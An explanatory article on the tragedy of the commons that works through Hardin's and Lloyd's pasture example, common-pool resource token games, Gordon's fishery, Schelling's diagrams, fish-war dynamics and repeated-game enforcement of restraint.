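# The tragedy of the commons among independent agents pursuing private rewards

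## What a commons dilemma is

In a commons dilemma, popularly called the tragedy of the commons, several agents share a limited resource. Each gains by taking more, but when they all do so, they end up worse off than if they had all taken less. The agents may be herders, fishing firms, countries or computer programs. Each chooses for itself and receives a private reward, a payment or score based only on its own results.

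The best-known example comes from the ecologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay "The Tragedy of the Commons," published in *Science*. Hardin imagined a pasture open to everyone, on which each herdsman keeps as many cattle as he can. Once the pasture is full, a herdsman considers adding one more animal. He owns the animal, so he keeps everything it earns. But it also eats grass that other cattle would have eaten, and all the herdsmen share that loss.

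Suppose ten herders share the pasture. Adding one more animal gains its owner 1 but does 3 in damage, which the ten bear equally. The owner's share of the damage is 0.3, so he comes out 0.7 ahead. The other nine lose 0.3 each, or 2.7 in total, so the group as a whole is 2 worse off.

The other nine herders can make the same calculation. If all ten add an animal, the total damage is 30. Each herder gains 1 but bears 3 of the damage, so he ends up 2 worse off than when he began. The table shows how one herder's result depends on what he and the others do.

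| | The other nine hold back | The other nine each add an animal |
|---|---|---|
| He holds back | 0 | −2.7 |
| He adds an animal | +0.7 | −2.0 |

He does 0.7 better in both columns if he adds the animal. But if all ten reason this way, each ends up at −2.0, when they could each have had 0.

Write *b* for the private gain from one more unit of use, *D* for the total damage it does and *n* for the number of agents who share that damage equally. The dilemma exists when

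*D*/*n* < *b* < *D*.

In words, the total damage exceeds the private gain, but one agent's share of the damage does not. Hardin gave the left half of this condition in *Tragedy of the Commons*, a late restatement for general readers, where he wrote that a self-seeking herdsman adds an animal because his private gain exceeds his share of the "commonized loss". The right half matters just as much, because if the animal did total damage of only 0.5, adding it would still harm the neighbours, but the group would gain overall and there would be no tragedy.

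The condition fails when the resource is abundant, because *D* is then close to zero. Hardin's example was the early American frontier, where settlers could kill as much game as they liked because the animals multiplied fast enough to replace the losses. The condition also fails when there are few users, because each bears a large share of the damage. With the figures above, two herders would each bear 1.5 for a gain of 1, so neither would add the animal. Three would be indifferent, and the dilemma begins with the fourth, although the grass and the cattle have not changed. The size of each herd can also matter. If damage falls in proportion to cattle owned, a man with half the cattle bears half the damage and has reason to stop adding animals while his neighbours with smaller herds continue.

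As the grass thins, each additional animal earns less, and a herder stops adding animals when the next one would earn only as much as his own share of the damage it does. This is too late for the group, but it does not follow that each man is compelled to increase his herd "without limit", as Hardin wrote in his 1968 essay. The economist H. Scott Gordon had already worked out in 1954 where such a process settles for a fishery.

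### The terms

A pasture of this sort is a common-pool resource because users are hard to exclude and each unit one user takes is lost to the others. Fishing grounds, forests and groundwater basins are also common-pool resources. The term does not specify who owns the resource. A state, a village or a company may own it and regulate its use. If no one regulates it and anyone may use it, it is open access, as Hardin's pasture was.

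Most of these resources renew themselves, so they have both a stock and a flow. The stock is the amount of the resource, here the living turf. The flow is the new growth that the stock produces in a period and that users can take, here a season's growth. Herds can return every year if they eat no more than the flow. If they eat more, they reduce the stock, and a smaller stock usually grows back less, so much of the damage from an extra animal may come in later seasons. A single figure for the damage, such as 3, has to include those later losses too.

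An externality is a cost or benefit of an agent's action that falls on others and is missing from the agent's own reward. In the example, it is the 2.7 that the nine neighbours lose. The economist Arthur Pigou gave the first systematic account of such effects in 1920, though apparently without using the word "externality" (Banner, 2018, *The Banality of the Commons*).

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. It need not be fair or pleasant for anyone. The herders are in a Nash equilibrium when all ten add an animal, because a herder who withdrew his while the others kept theirs would fall from −2.0 to −2.7. The social optimum is the set of choices that gives the group the largest total reward. Here, that means nobody adds an animal. In a commons dilemma, the Nash equilibrium differs from the social optimum.

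### How it differs from related problems

The table resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects are held in separate cells. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess, and both serve longer than if both had kept silent. Two herders are in the same position if, for example, an extra animal does total damage of 1.5. A herder who adds one alone then gains 0.25, but if both add one, each loses 0.5.

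A real commons usually differs from the prisoner's dilemma. A herder decides how many animals to keep, rather than choosing between two options. His best choice may depend on what the other herders do, because an extra animal is worth less on a crowded pasture than on an empty one, whereas a suspect's best choice is the same whatever his partner does. With two players, each can also work out from his own result what the other did. Among ten or a thousand, a herder who finds the grass short may not know whose cattle ate it, and he cannot retaliate against one offender by overgrazing without hurting everyone else. Overgrazing this year also leaves a poorer pasture next year, whereas prisoners who play again face the same sentences.

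Contributing to a public good reverses the incentives of the pasture, because the person who acts bears a loss while the others gain. A public good, such as a free television broadcast, is open to everyone, and one person's use leaves just as much for the rest, whereas herders can destroy a pasture by using it. Suppose that contributing costs a person 1 and produces benefits of 3, shared equally by ten people. The contributor gets back 0.3 and is 0.7 worse off, while the group as a whole gains 2. The selfish choice is therefore to contribute nothing, and typically too little of the good is produced.

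William Forster Lloyd, professor of political economy at Oxford, described both problems in lectures he published in 1833, which Banner quotes. In his example of contributing, two people labour jointly and split the proceeds. Either of them would receive only half of the extra benefit from working harder, so each has half the motive for effort that he would have alone. In his example of taking, the two share a purse from which each may spend freely. The loss falls on both, so each spends a guinea with as little thought as he would give to half a guinea of his own. Lloyd concluded that among "a multitude" of partners, the motives for effort and for economy both disappear. Working commons tend to involve both problems, since somebody must mend the fences on a pasture as well as limit the cattle.

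### Why the ruin is emergent

An emergent outcome is a property of the group's joint behaviour that is not part of any agent's objective. Each of the ten herders wants as much income from cattle as he can get, but none wants bare ground, and most would pay something to avoid it.

Lloyd's test for where the ruin comes from was to give the land to one man. In the passage that EncycloSearch's *William Forster Lloyd* reproduces, a person who puts more cattle into his own field, when the field had just enough grass before, "reaps no benefit from the additional cattle". What the new animals eat comes out of the mouths of the old ones. In the numbers above, a sole owner would gain 1 and bear the whole damage of 3, so he would leave the animal out. He may be every bit as greedy as the ten herders. Only the division of rewards has changed, and with it the result. (He must also care about next season's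 grass, since a sole owner in a great hurry for income can run down his own land.)

The ten herders could also avoid the problem without a single owner by pooling their earnings and dividing them equally. A herder who adds an animal then receives 0.1 of its gain and still bears 0.3 of its damage, so he has no reason to add it. The problem arises on the open pasture because each herder keeps all of his gains while sharing the losses with the others. But pooling has the drawback shown in Lloyd's first example, that a man who keeps a tenth of what he earns has less reason to look after his animals.

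Hardin's restatement compares private and shared grazing land in northern Africa. Satellite photographs in 1974 showed a dark patch of 390 square miles, which turned out to be a fenced ranch with plenty of grass. Outside the fence, where nomads grazed their herds freely, the ground cover was devastated. The ranch's owners divided it into five sections and moved their animals to a new one each year, so each section rested for four years. Hardin attributed the difference to private property. The example fits his account but doesn't isolate the effect of ownership, because the ranch also had a fence and a system of rotation, and herds kept out by a fence have to graze somewhere else. Hardin also wrote of "owners" in the plural. If several people ran the ranch together, it illustrates the effects of exclusion and a firm rule at least as well as those of single ownership.

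Lloyd was trying to improve Thomas Malthus's theory of population, which held that people have too many children because passion overcomes their judgement. Lloyd concluded from his comparison that people with perfectly sound judgement could do the same. Each might foresee the consequences clearly and still act as though he could not reason at all, because most of the harm from his choice fell on others. The fault might then lie in "the constitution of the society" and not in its members. Herders who are each sensible can therefore still ruin a pasture, so a ruined pasture is poor evidence that they were foolish or unusually greedy.

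### Independence is an assumption

All of this assumes that the agents are independent, meaning that they choose separately, each for its own reward, with no shared objective or binding agreement. The ten herders can be independent in this sense even if they know one another, understand the arithmetic and talk about it every evening. If they agree to hold back but nothing enforces the agreement, the payoffs in the table stay the same. Each herder is 2 better off when all hold back than when all add an animal, but each can still gain 0.7 by breaking his word.

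The assumption fails if the herders care about one another. Suppose a herder counts each unit his neighbours lose as some fraction of a unit lost to himself. He gains 0.7 and they lose 2.7, so he will hold back if that fraction exceeds 0.7/2.7, or about 0.26. This pasture would therefore be saved if every herder cared slightly more than a quarter as much about his neighbours' losses as about his own.

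It also fails if the group can impose a sanction, a penalty for an agent's conduct. Here any penalty above 0.7 is enough if it is certain to be imposed. The penalty can be informal, as with the Hutterites, a religious people in the northwestern United States who hold goods in common. Hardin claimed that shame keeps members in line in colonies of fewer than about 150 people, and that near that size they begin to contribute less and demand more. He gave no data for the threshold, so the example is better read as a concession that shame can work in small groups than as a measurement of the size at which it stops working. Some English villages had a formal limit called a stint, a fixed number of animals that each herdsman could graze. Defenders of the common fields emphasized such rules in the long dispute over enclosure, the conversion of common land into private holdings. According to Banner,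 they told their critics that the fields were not open to all and that established norms governed their use.

Hardin doubted that goodwill alone could keep users restrained. He argued that one selfish user gains an advantage over the restrained ones, and that some of them, seeing that they are losing, then rush to get their share before the resource is gone. The table supports the first claim, since restraint earns 0.7 less than taking. The second claim is about how people respond to being exploited, which cannot be calculated from the table.

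### Lloyd, Hardin and population

Lloyd and Hardin both used the pasture to illustrate arguments about population. Lloyd's lectures were about the checks to population, and he used the cattle to explain why prudent labourers might still have large families. He wrote that the field for employment is itself a common. Every child enters it with a pair of hands, as a calf enters the pasture with a set of teeth, and the competition for work falls on everyone's children. Hardin took the example from Lloyd for an essay that was chiefly an argument for limits on childbearing. One of its headings read "Freedom to Breed is Intolerable", and the remedy he proposed was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello note that the need to control population growth is a recurring theme in both his academic and his popular work. Critics have called his views on population simplistic,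 eugenicist and racist, but the analysis of the pasture does not depend on those views.

Hardin and Lloyd disagreed about why part of the cost of having children fell on others. Hardin blamed the welfare state, which spared improvident parents the consequences of having large families. Lloyd wrote when labourers could expect little such support, and Banner argues that Lloyd would have thought the welfare state irrelevant, since parents would still not bear the full cost of adding one more worker to a crowded market.

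Readers soon forgot the population argument. Banner reports that a 1975 law school anthology presented the essay purely as a lesson about property. He finds the same lesson in Aristotle, who observed that people take the least care of what they hold in common, and in the English farming writer Walter Blith, who complained in 1652 that every man put as many animals as he could on an unlimited common. Hardin devoted five short paragraphs to the mechanism, with no mathematics beyond adding and subtracting one. Banner suggests that this brevity helped make the essay famous and that its most important contribution may have been the name "tragedy of the commons".

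Other scholars also criticized Hardin's use of the word "commons", saying that he had confused open access with commons that a group governs. He later said that he should have written of the "unmanaged" commons. Joseph Townsend, an English physician, had included that qualification in 1786, when he wrote that it was well known that "our commons, without stint [limits on grazing], starve all our cattle".

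## Theory of a single choice: why private rewards lead to overuse

Hardin's herdsman decides only whether to add one more animal. Economists usually study a game in which each user decides how much to take, because they can then calculate how far use exceeds the social optimum and how much the group loses as a result.

### The token game

Each of *n* users has some tokens and divides them between two uses. A token in the safe use pays 5, whatever anyone else does. The tokens in the shared resource pay the group a total of

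23*X* − 0.25*X*²,

where *X* is the number of tokens that all the users together put in. The users share this total in proportion to their tokens, so someone who supplied a tenth of the tokens receives a tenth of the payment. A token could stand for a day's work, which a fisher can spend at sea or in a job ashore.

Walker, Gardner and Ostrom (1990), in *Rent dissipation in a limited-access common-pool resource*, used these figures with groups of eight. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2002), in *Appropriating the Commons*, give the same formula and report that each player had 10 tokens in some sessions and 25 in others. They treat the 5 as a cost of using the resource instead of income given up, which changes each player's total by a constant but does not affect the incentives.

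Dividing the group's payment by *X* gives the return on each token in the resource, 23 − 0.25*X*. Every token added lowers the return on all the others by 0.25. A user who puts in *x* tokens therefore earns

*x*(18 − 0.25*X*)

more than the same tokens would have paid in the safe use. The sum of these surpluses over all users is the rent, 18*X* − 0.25*X*².

Another token in the resource benefits the group as long as it adds more to the group's payment than the 5 it would earn in the safe use. It adds 23 − 0.5*X*, which is its own return minus the 0.25 by which it lowers the return on each token already there. This equals 5 when *X* = 36, the social optimum. Each token then returns 14, which is 9 more than in the safe use, so the rent is 36 × 9 = 324. Eight equal users would put in 4.5 tokens each. If they can't split a token, four of them can put in 4 each and the other four 5 each.

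A user pursuing a private reward counts only the loss on his own tokens. If the others have put in *Y* tokens, his surplus is *x*(18 − 0.25*x* − 0.25*Y*), which is largest when

*x* = 36 − *Y*/2.

When all eight users choose the same number of tokens, *Y* is 7*x*, and the solution, *x* = 8, is the Nash equilibrium. Each user earns a surplus of 16 and would earn 15.75 if he alone switched to 7 or 9 tokens. The total is 64 tokens, and the rent is 128, or 39.5% of the maximum.

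| Tokens in the resource | Return per token | Rent | What the total represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 14 | 324 | Social optimum |
| 64 | 7 | 128 | Nash equilibrium with eight users |
| 72 | 5 | 0 | Rent has vanished |

The herders' condition, *D*/*n* < *b* < *D*, explains why use passes 36 tokens and stops at 64. At 36, another token earns its owner 9 and does 9 in damage, but he bears only 1.125 of that damage because he holds 4.5 of the 36 tokens. At 64, another token earns him 2 and does 16 in damage, of which he bears 2. His gain now only equals his share of the damage, so he stops.

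The 39.5% refers to rent alone. When income from the safe use is included, each user with 10 tokens earns 66 in equilibrium but could have earned 90.5, a loss of a little over a quarter. *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009), a Nobel lecture, reports that people who play this game in laboratories put in even more than the predicted 64 tokens.

### What the numbers correct in the herdsman story

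In the token game, overuse stops well short of Hardin's "without limit." Eight users with 25 tokens each could put in 200, but in equilibrium they keep 136 out. If they put in all 200, each token would return −27. Giving them more tokens would not change the equilibrium, because the formula for a user's best choice does not include the number of tokens they own. *Endowment Inequality in Common Pool Resource Games* (2026) derives the same prediction for groups in which some users have more tokens than others, but its student players did not behave that way.

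Unlike the herdsman in the earlier table, a user does best to put in half a token less for each token the others add. He would put in 36 tokens if he had the resource to himself, 8 if the others put in 56, and none if they put in 72.

This makes restraint by one person largely ineffective. Suppose that one of the eight users stays out to protect the resource, and the others know it. The remaining seven now put in 9 tokens each, so total use falls only from 64 to 63. The user who stays out gives up his surplus of 16, while the surplus of each of the others rises from 16 to 20.25.

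The waste also grows with the number of users. With *n* users, each puts in 72/(*n* + 1) tokens in equilibrium, and the group keeps a share of the maximum rent equal to

4*n*/(*n* + 1)².

| Users | Tokens each | Total tokens | Share of maximum rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 36 | 100% |
| 2 | 24 | 48 | 88.9% |
| 8 | 8 | 64 | 39.5% |
| 20 | 3.4 | 68.6 | 18.1% |

The table assumes that every user has enough tokens and can divide them. The figures 23, 0.25 and 5 all cancel out of the formula for the share of rent wasted, so the formula holds for any resource whose return per token falls in a straight line. Eight users would waste more rent on a richer fishing ground, but the same fraction of it. When users can choose how much to take, two are enough for some overuse. In the herders' example the dilemma began with the fourth man because each could only add a whole animal or none.

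### Free entry and Gordon's fishery

As the number of users grows, total use approaches 72 tokens and the rent approaches zero. *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (Gordon, 1954) explained this limiting case for fisheries. A newcomer with one boat on an open-access fishing ground compares what the average boat earns with what he could earn elsewhere, and almost all of the loss he causes falls on other people's boats. So boats keep arriving until the average return falls to the cost of sending one out. In the token game, the equivalent of that cost is the 5 a token would have earned outside, and the average return falls to 5 at *X* = 72.

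Gordon concluded that most of what people called depletion or overexploitation in fisheries arose because the sea's resources "yield no economic rent". In his account, the fishers need not be destitute and the fish need not die out. At 72 tokens, each fisher earns what he would have earned ashore, but the group puts in twice the optimal number of tokens and receives 360 instead of 504.

Maximizing the payment from the resource would still mean overusing it. The payment peaks at 529, when users put in 46 tokens. The last ten of these tokens add 25 to the payment but would have earned 50 in the safe use.

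*The Nature of Common Pool Resource Problems* retells a case from a Sri Lankan fishing village where villagers could gain by adding a net even when it added little or nothing to the catch. Early in the twentieth century, the villagers took turns using about 20 large nets. Each net was divided into eight shares, so a man with one share received 1/160 of the year's catch. If two sons inherited his share jointly, each would receive 1/320. If they helped build another net, they could have 1/168 each. If the catch stayed the same, everything the new net earned for its builders came from the other owners' shares.

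By 1971 the village had 100 nets, although 20 to 30 would probably have been best given conditions in the fishery, and the average net was used only seven times a year. Besides inheritance, the pressures included a rise of about 400 percent in the price of fish after a new road and an ice factory opened, and the government's decision to let outsiders buy shares. Higher prices can justify more fishing, but they hardly justify nets that lie idle for most of the year.

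### Schelling's diagrams

The economist Thomas Schelling devised a diagram for choices between two options. The first example in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) is ice hockey players who went without helmets because the others did. One player told *Newsweek* that if the league made helmets compulsory, everyone would wear one and nobody would mind.

The diagram's horizontal axis shows the number of other people who choose restraint. One curve shows what a person earns by also choosing restraint, and the other shows what that person earns by taking. Schelling assumed that everyone faces the same payoffs and that only the number of people making each choice matters.

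The token game fits this form if each of the eight users must put in either 4.5 or 8 tokens. The table lists some points on the two curves, with payoffs measured as surplus over the safe use.

| Others who restrain themselves (of seven) | Payoff from taking (8 tokens) | Payoff from restraint (4.5 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 12.9 |
| 1 | 23 | 16.9 |
| 4 | 44 | 28.7 |
| 7 | 65 | 40.5 |

At any point on the axis, a person's better choice is the one with the higher curve. The taking curve is higher at every point, so taking is a dominant choice, one that is best whatever the others do. Everyone therefore takes, and the equilibrium is at the left end of the taking curve, where each person earns 16. If everyone held back, each would earn 40.5, at the right end of the restraint curve. The equilibrium is therefore deficient, meaning that another available outcome would leave everybody better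 off. Both curves also rise to the right, since each person gains when another one holds back. Schelling called a situation with these features a multiperson prisoner's dilemma.

The gap between the curves is the temptation to take. It grows from about 3 when nobody else holds back to 24.5 when everyone else does, so restraint becomes harder to maintain as it spreads. Schelling also drew cases in which the gap narrows and a smaller penalty is enough to keep a large group restrained. He showed, too, that full restraint need not be best for the group. In one diagram, which he compared to a scheme for rationing road use, the total is highest when about three quarters of the people take part. He suggested that such a scheme restricts each driver too much, and that allowing four days of driving a week might be better than allowing three.

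He also asked how many people must hold back together before they do better than if everyone took. In the table, two are enough, and they would earn 16.9 each instead of 16. They may resent the other six, who earn 30 each, but they still gain. This result assumes that outsiders, the users who don't hold back, put in exactly 8 tokens each. If outsiders can put in any number up to 25, they put in more when others hold back, so six of the eight users must hold back before those six gain. The two outsiders then put in 15 tokens each and earn more than three times as much as the people holding back. Schelling made a similar point about whaling. If enough ships hunt without restraint, the other whalers won't gain by limiting their own catch, however many of them do so.

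The curves can also cross, and then neither choice is dominant. *The Nature of Common Pool Resource Problems* gives the example of two farmers who depend on the same ditches. When one farmer can do all the maintenance and neglect would be disastrous, each will work if the other doesn't. When the work takes both of them, each will work only if the other does, and the danger is that neither starts.

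In some commons the users crowd the best location. The same paper describes two fishers who choose between a good spot and a poor one and split the catch if they choose the same spot. Suppose the good spot yields 10 and the poor one 4. Both fishers choose the good spot and get 5 each, because either would get only 4 by moving to the poor spot. They waste the 4 they could have caught there. If they tossed a coin for the good spot and kept to the result, each would get 7 on average.

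### Which assumption carries the result

The calculation of 64 tokens assumes that users know the payoffs, care only about their own, choose once and cannot make binding agreements. Some of these assumptions matter more than others.

Users need little knowledge to overuse the resource. Suppose they are unsure of the figures 23 and 0.25 and know only their averages. If they aim for the highest average reward, they make the same choices as before, because a user's surplus is a weighted sum of the two figures. Gordon's newcomers need to know even less, since they only have to notice that boats earn more than jobs ashore.

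Users who choose only once have no later round in which to reward restraint or respond to overuse. A binding agreement could still prevent overuse. Eight selfish users would all sign an enforceable contract to put in 4.5 tokens each, since it would raise each one's surplus from 16 to 40.5. They need the contract only because each user's own reward gives him a reason to put in more.

The private reward is therefore the assumption that carries the result. *Endowment Inequality in Common Pool Resource Games* includes a formula that makes this easy to check. Let γ be the weight a user gives to a unit of someone else's earnings, compared with a unit of his own. With eight such users, each puts in

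72/(9 + 7γ)

tokens in equilibrium. If γ is 0, this is 8. If γ is 1, it is 4.5, exactly the social optimum, although the users still choose once, separately and without an agreement. Caring a quarter as much about others as about oneself is enough to raise the rent from 39.5% of the maximum to about 76%. If γ is negative, as it is for spiteful users, they take more than selfish ones would.

This formula assumes that everyone cares equally and that nobody minds being exploited. Falk and colleagues analyse people who dislike unequal earnings, especially when they earn less than others. Such a person will hold back only if others do too. Falk and colleagues show that the game can then have both efficient and inefficient equilibria, so the users need some way to settle on an efficient one. They also find that selfish users determine the outcome when they share the resource with fair-minded users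 and there are no sanctions or communication.

### Remedies as changes to the payoffs

A tax, a quota and a single owner all work by changing what a user can gain from adding another token. A tax charges the user for the damage that token does to others. At the social optimum, the other seven users hold 31.5 tokens, and each of those earns 0.25 less when the user adds another, so the externality is 7.875. If every token in the resource is taxed at that amount, each user puts in 4.5 tokens in equilibrium.

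The tax must equal the externality at the optimum. At the untaxed equilibrium, the others hold 56 tokens, so the externality is 14. A regulator who measured the externality there and set the tax at 14 would reduce total use to about 14 tokens, far below the optimum.

Users have a good reason to oppose even the correct tax. It collects 283.5 of the 324 in rent and leaves each user a surplus of about 5, compared with 16 under overuse. The government can solve this by returning the money in equal payments of about 35.4, which raises each user's surplus to 40.5. It cannot return the money in proportion to the tokens each user put in, because that would cancel the tax.

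A quota of 4.5 tokens per user leaves the rent with the users but gives them a strong incentive to cheat. If the others obey, a user with 25 tokens who could cheat unseen would put in about 20 and raise his surplus from 40.5 to 102.5. Even if detection were certain, the penalty would have to exceed 62 to deter him. A regulator can also let users trade their quotas, so that those who can use the resource more cheaply buy from the others.

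In *Comparing Regulations to Protect the Commons* (2009), Ambec, Garapin and colleagues tested fixed quotas, tradable quotas and an access fee combined with a subsidy. In theory, all three reduce use to the same target without hurting any user. In the experiment, all three reduced use about equally, although results varied more under the fee, and none made every user better off. The fee was better than tradable quotas at selecting the most efficient users.

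A single owner, like the one in Lloyd's comparison, needs no tax or quota. With *n* = 1 in the formula, he puts in 36 tokens. The other seven users lose access, but the gain is large enough to compensate them. If one of the eight paid each of the others 16 to leave, he would spend 112 and keep 212. Dividing the resource into eight private plots has the same effect on use if the damage on each plot stays there. Each owner would then put in 4.5 tokens and earn a surplus of 40.5. Division may work for a pasture, but not for a fishery where the fish swim between plots.

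Economists disagree about whether the basic remedy is coercion or ownership. Karpoff (2021) criticizes Hardin for blaming the problem on free will in a world with limited capacity and for emphasizing coercive policies. He contrasts Hardin's approach with an earlier literature on property rights, in which he includes Gordon. In the token game, either approach can reach 36 tokens, but they differ in who receives the rent and how much enforcement costs.

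That loss limits how much any remedy is worth. Moving from 64 tokens to 36 adds 196 to the rent, so a system of inspectors, courts and fences that costs more than 196 leaves the group worse off than overuse did. *The Nature of Common Pool Resource Problems* therefore counts a situation as a dilemma only if a feasible alternative would still be better after subtracting the costs of governing it. A shared resource may also need no remedy. If each of the eight users had only 4 tokens, they would put in all 32, and the group would lose if anyone made them use less.

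## Theory over time: renewal, patience and repeated meeting

In the token game, past use has no effect on the resource, but in a fishery or on a pasture, what users take this season changes how much there is next season. Users can therefore harm one another in later seasons too, but each also has a selfish reason to hold back, because they will want fish or grass next season.

### How a stock renews itself

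Biologists often describe renewal with the logistic curve. Let *S* be the stock, *K* the largest stock that the habitat can support, and *r* the growth rate of a very small stock. In one period the stock grows by

*rS*(1 − *S*/*K*).

A stock adds little when it is small, because few animals are breeding, and when it is near capacity, because food and space run short. Growth is largest at half of capacity, *S* = *K*/2, where it equals *rK*/4. This amount is the maximum sustainable yield, the most that users can take every period without shrinking the stock.

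Suppose a fishery has a capacity of 1,000 tonnes and *r* is 0.4. A stock of 500 tonnes grows by 100 tonnes a year, but a stock of 200 or 800 grows by only 64. Users can therefore land 64 tonnes a year indefinitely from a healthy stock or a badly depleted one, and they can't tell which they have from the catch alone. A fixed catch of 100 tonnes is risky because if a bad year cuts the stock to 400, it grows by only 96, and the same catch then shrinks it faster each year until it is gone.

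*Some aspects of the dynamics of populations* (Schaefer, 1954; published in Spanish as *Algunos aspectos de la dinamica de las poblaciones*, 1955) applies the curve to commercial fishing and adds a second equation for fishing effort. Effort grows while the stock is above the level at which another boat breaks even, and shrinks while it is below. This equation shows how Gordon's free entry plays out over time, with the fishery settling only at the break-even stock. If that is 300 tonnes in the example, the yearly catch settles at 84 tonnes instead of 100. If high fishing costs raise the break-even stock to 600 tonnes, limits on fishing cannot raise the sustained catch, although they may still save money.

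With break-even at 30% of capacity, Schaefer found that stock and effort swing above and below that resting point before settling if effort responds quickly compared with the growth of the fish. If effort responds slowly enough, the stock declines without swinging. In both of his worked cases, the catch temporarily exceeds the maximum sustainable yield because the boats are removing fish that accumulated before the fishery began. A manager who promises to restore the best catches on record may therefore be promising more than the stock can sustain.

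Schaefer also fitted the curve to Pacific halibut south of Cape Spencer, where the catch per unit of fishing gear fell from 117.5 pounds in 1915 to 34.7 in 1930 and recovered to 85.9 by 1947. He estimated a maximum sustainable yield of about 28 million pounds a year, or about 37 million if the unfished stock had been as large as some early records implied. He could say with some confidence that the stock had fallen too low, but not where the curve peaked. He also warned that for some fish the peak probably comes below half of capacity.

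### The fish war

Schaefer's fishers respond only to current profit. *The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) gives two users foresight. Each knows how the stock renews and anticipates what the other will do, but reacts only to the present stock, not to anyone's past behaviour. *Fish Wars* extends the model to *n* users.

The stock that users leave in the water grows to that amount raised to the power *a*, where *a* is below 1. An unfished stock settles at 1, so all quantities are fractions of the unfished stock. A user's reward for a season is the logarithm of his catch, so a 1% larger catch adds the same reward whether the catch is large or small. He values a reward one season later at δ times the same reward now, where δ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1.

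Consider a user who leaves 1% more fish in the water. Next season's stock is then *a*% larger, and so is his catch if everyone takes the usual fraction. The season after that it is *a*²% larger, and so on. After discounting, these gains add up to

*a*δ + (*a*δ)² + (*a*δ)³ + … = *a*δ/(1 − *a*δ).

He weighs this against the catch he gives up now, and he does best when the stock left in the water equals *a*δ/(1 − *a*δ) times his own catch. With *a* = 0.5 and δ = 0.95, the multiple is about 0.905.

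A sole owner therefore leaves 0.905 tonnes for every tonne he takes, which is 47.5% of the stock. If there are five users, each makes the same comparison between his own catch and the fish left in the water. But there are now five catches and only one remaining stock, so together they take 5 tonnes for every 0.905 they leave, and only 15% stays in the water. In general the share left is

*a*δ/(*n*(1 − *a*δ) + *a*δ).

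When *a* is 0.5, the stock at the start of each season settles at this same figure.

| Users | Steady stock | Total catch per season | Catch per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.03 |

The stock that a sole owner would maintain is also the social optimum for any number of equal users. Five users acting independently end up with about a third of that stock and about half of the sole owner's total catch.

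The stock shrinks as users join, but it never vanishes. Even a hundred users would leave almost 1% of it each season. Much of this resilience comes from the growth rule, under which a stock of 0.01 grows tenfold in one season. A logistic stock with *r* = 0.4 can grow by at most 40% in a season, so it dies out if users keep leaving less than 71% of it. Users who understood this might leave more than they do in the fish war, but they might still not leave enough.

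Other models do allow ruin. Sorger (1998), in *Markov Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games*, finds that taking as much as possible is an equilibrium if there are enough users. In a model by the economist Partha Dasgupta and his co-authors, a crash in the resource's productivity, an overshoot in population or a fall in the cost of harvesting can ruin an unmanaged common. The cost of harvesting matters because fish become harder to find as they become scarce, and selfish users stop when the next one costs more to catch than it sells for. Better equipment lowers that cost, so they stop when fewer fish are left.

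Patience can help preserve a shared resource. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) computes how self-interested users would draw on a shared energy reserve. They sustain it at a discount factor of 0.95 and deplete it only when they put less weight on the future.

### Equilibria in which users take too little

*The Tragedy of the Commons?* (Dutta and Sundaram, 1993) shows that selfish users who can see ahead do not always overuse a resource, although the fish war seems to suggest that they do. The paper characterizes all the memoryless equilibria of games like the fish war, meaning those in which each user's choice depends only on the current stock, and gives an example in which users take less than is socially optimal.

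An invented game shows how this can happen. Two users share a stock that is nearly full. If each takes 1 a season, the stock stays nearly full. If either takes 3, it falls to half full, where it renews faster and could yield 2 each forever. But both expect a scramble at that point, in which each takes 3 and nothing survives. Scrambling is then the best choice, because a user who took only 2 would lose the rest anyway.

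At the nearly full stock, with a discount factor of 0.9, taking 1 every season forever is worth 10, while taking 3 now and 3 in next season's scramble is worth only 5.7. Neither user will therefore start to run the stock down, although each would earn 21 if they could bring it to half full and keep it there. The stock stays larger than it should be because each user fears what the other would do with a smaller one.

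The users do not need to remember who did what, because the lower stock itself triggers the scramble. But they must be patient enough (δ of at least about 0.82 in this game), their behaviour must change sharply at some stock level, and both must expect a scramble. If both instead expected restraint at half stock, they could reach the efficient outcome.

That last escape depends on the invented game's few, widely spaced choices. In the games that Dutta and Sundaram study, memoryless equilibria always give the users less than they could have had. Their result therefore corrects a prediction about the stock but gives no reason for optimism about the users' welfare. A regulator who saw plenty of fish could not conclude that the users had solved their problem.

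### How repeated meeting can sustain restraint

Users who remember past behaviour can agree to restrain themselves tomorrow only if everyone does so today. Suppose the eight users, with 25 tokens each, play the token game repeatedly with no known end. They agree that each will put in 4.5 tokens, the socially optimal amount, as long as everyone has done so in the past. If anyone puts in more, they all return permanently to the Nash equilibrium of 8 tokens each.

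Each user has three surpluses to compare:

- 40.5 a round if everyone holds back
- 102.5 in the round when he cheats, by putting in his best reply of 20.25 tokens while the others put in 4.5
- 16 a round after the others return to Nash play

A reward of 1 in every round, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − δ). Restraint is therefore at least as good as cheating when

40.5/(1 − δ) ≥ 102.5 + 16δ/(1 − δ).

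Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (102.5 − 40.5)/(102.5 − 16) ≈ 0.72.

The numerator is what the cheat gains in one round. If the users can meet this condition, they reach the optimum without a tax, a quota or an enforceable contract, even though each cares only about his own reward. The threat is credible because 8 tokens is each user's best choice once the others have gone back to 8.

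The discount factor can also reflect the chance that there will be no next round. Perfectly patient users could sustain the optimum if each round had a 72% chance of being followed by another. If rounds are a year apart and sure to continue, the condition holds at interest rates of up to almost 40% a year, so it isn't demanding. For users with only 10 tokens each, the required discount factor falls to about 0.59, because a cheat can put in no more than 10.

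The punishment also does not have to last forever. Each round lowers the cheat's payoff by 24.5 compared with restraint. At a discount factor of 0.9, four rounds are enough to outweigh his gain of 62, and then everyone can go back to 4.5 tokens.

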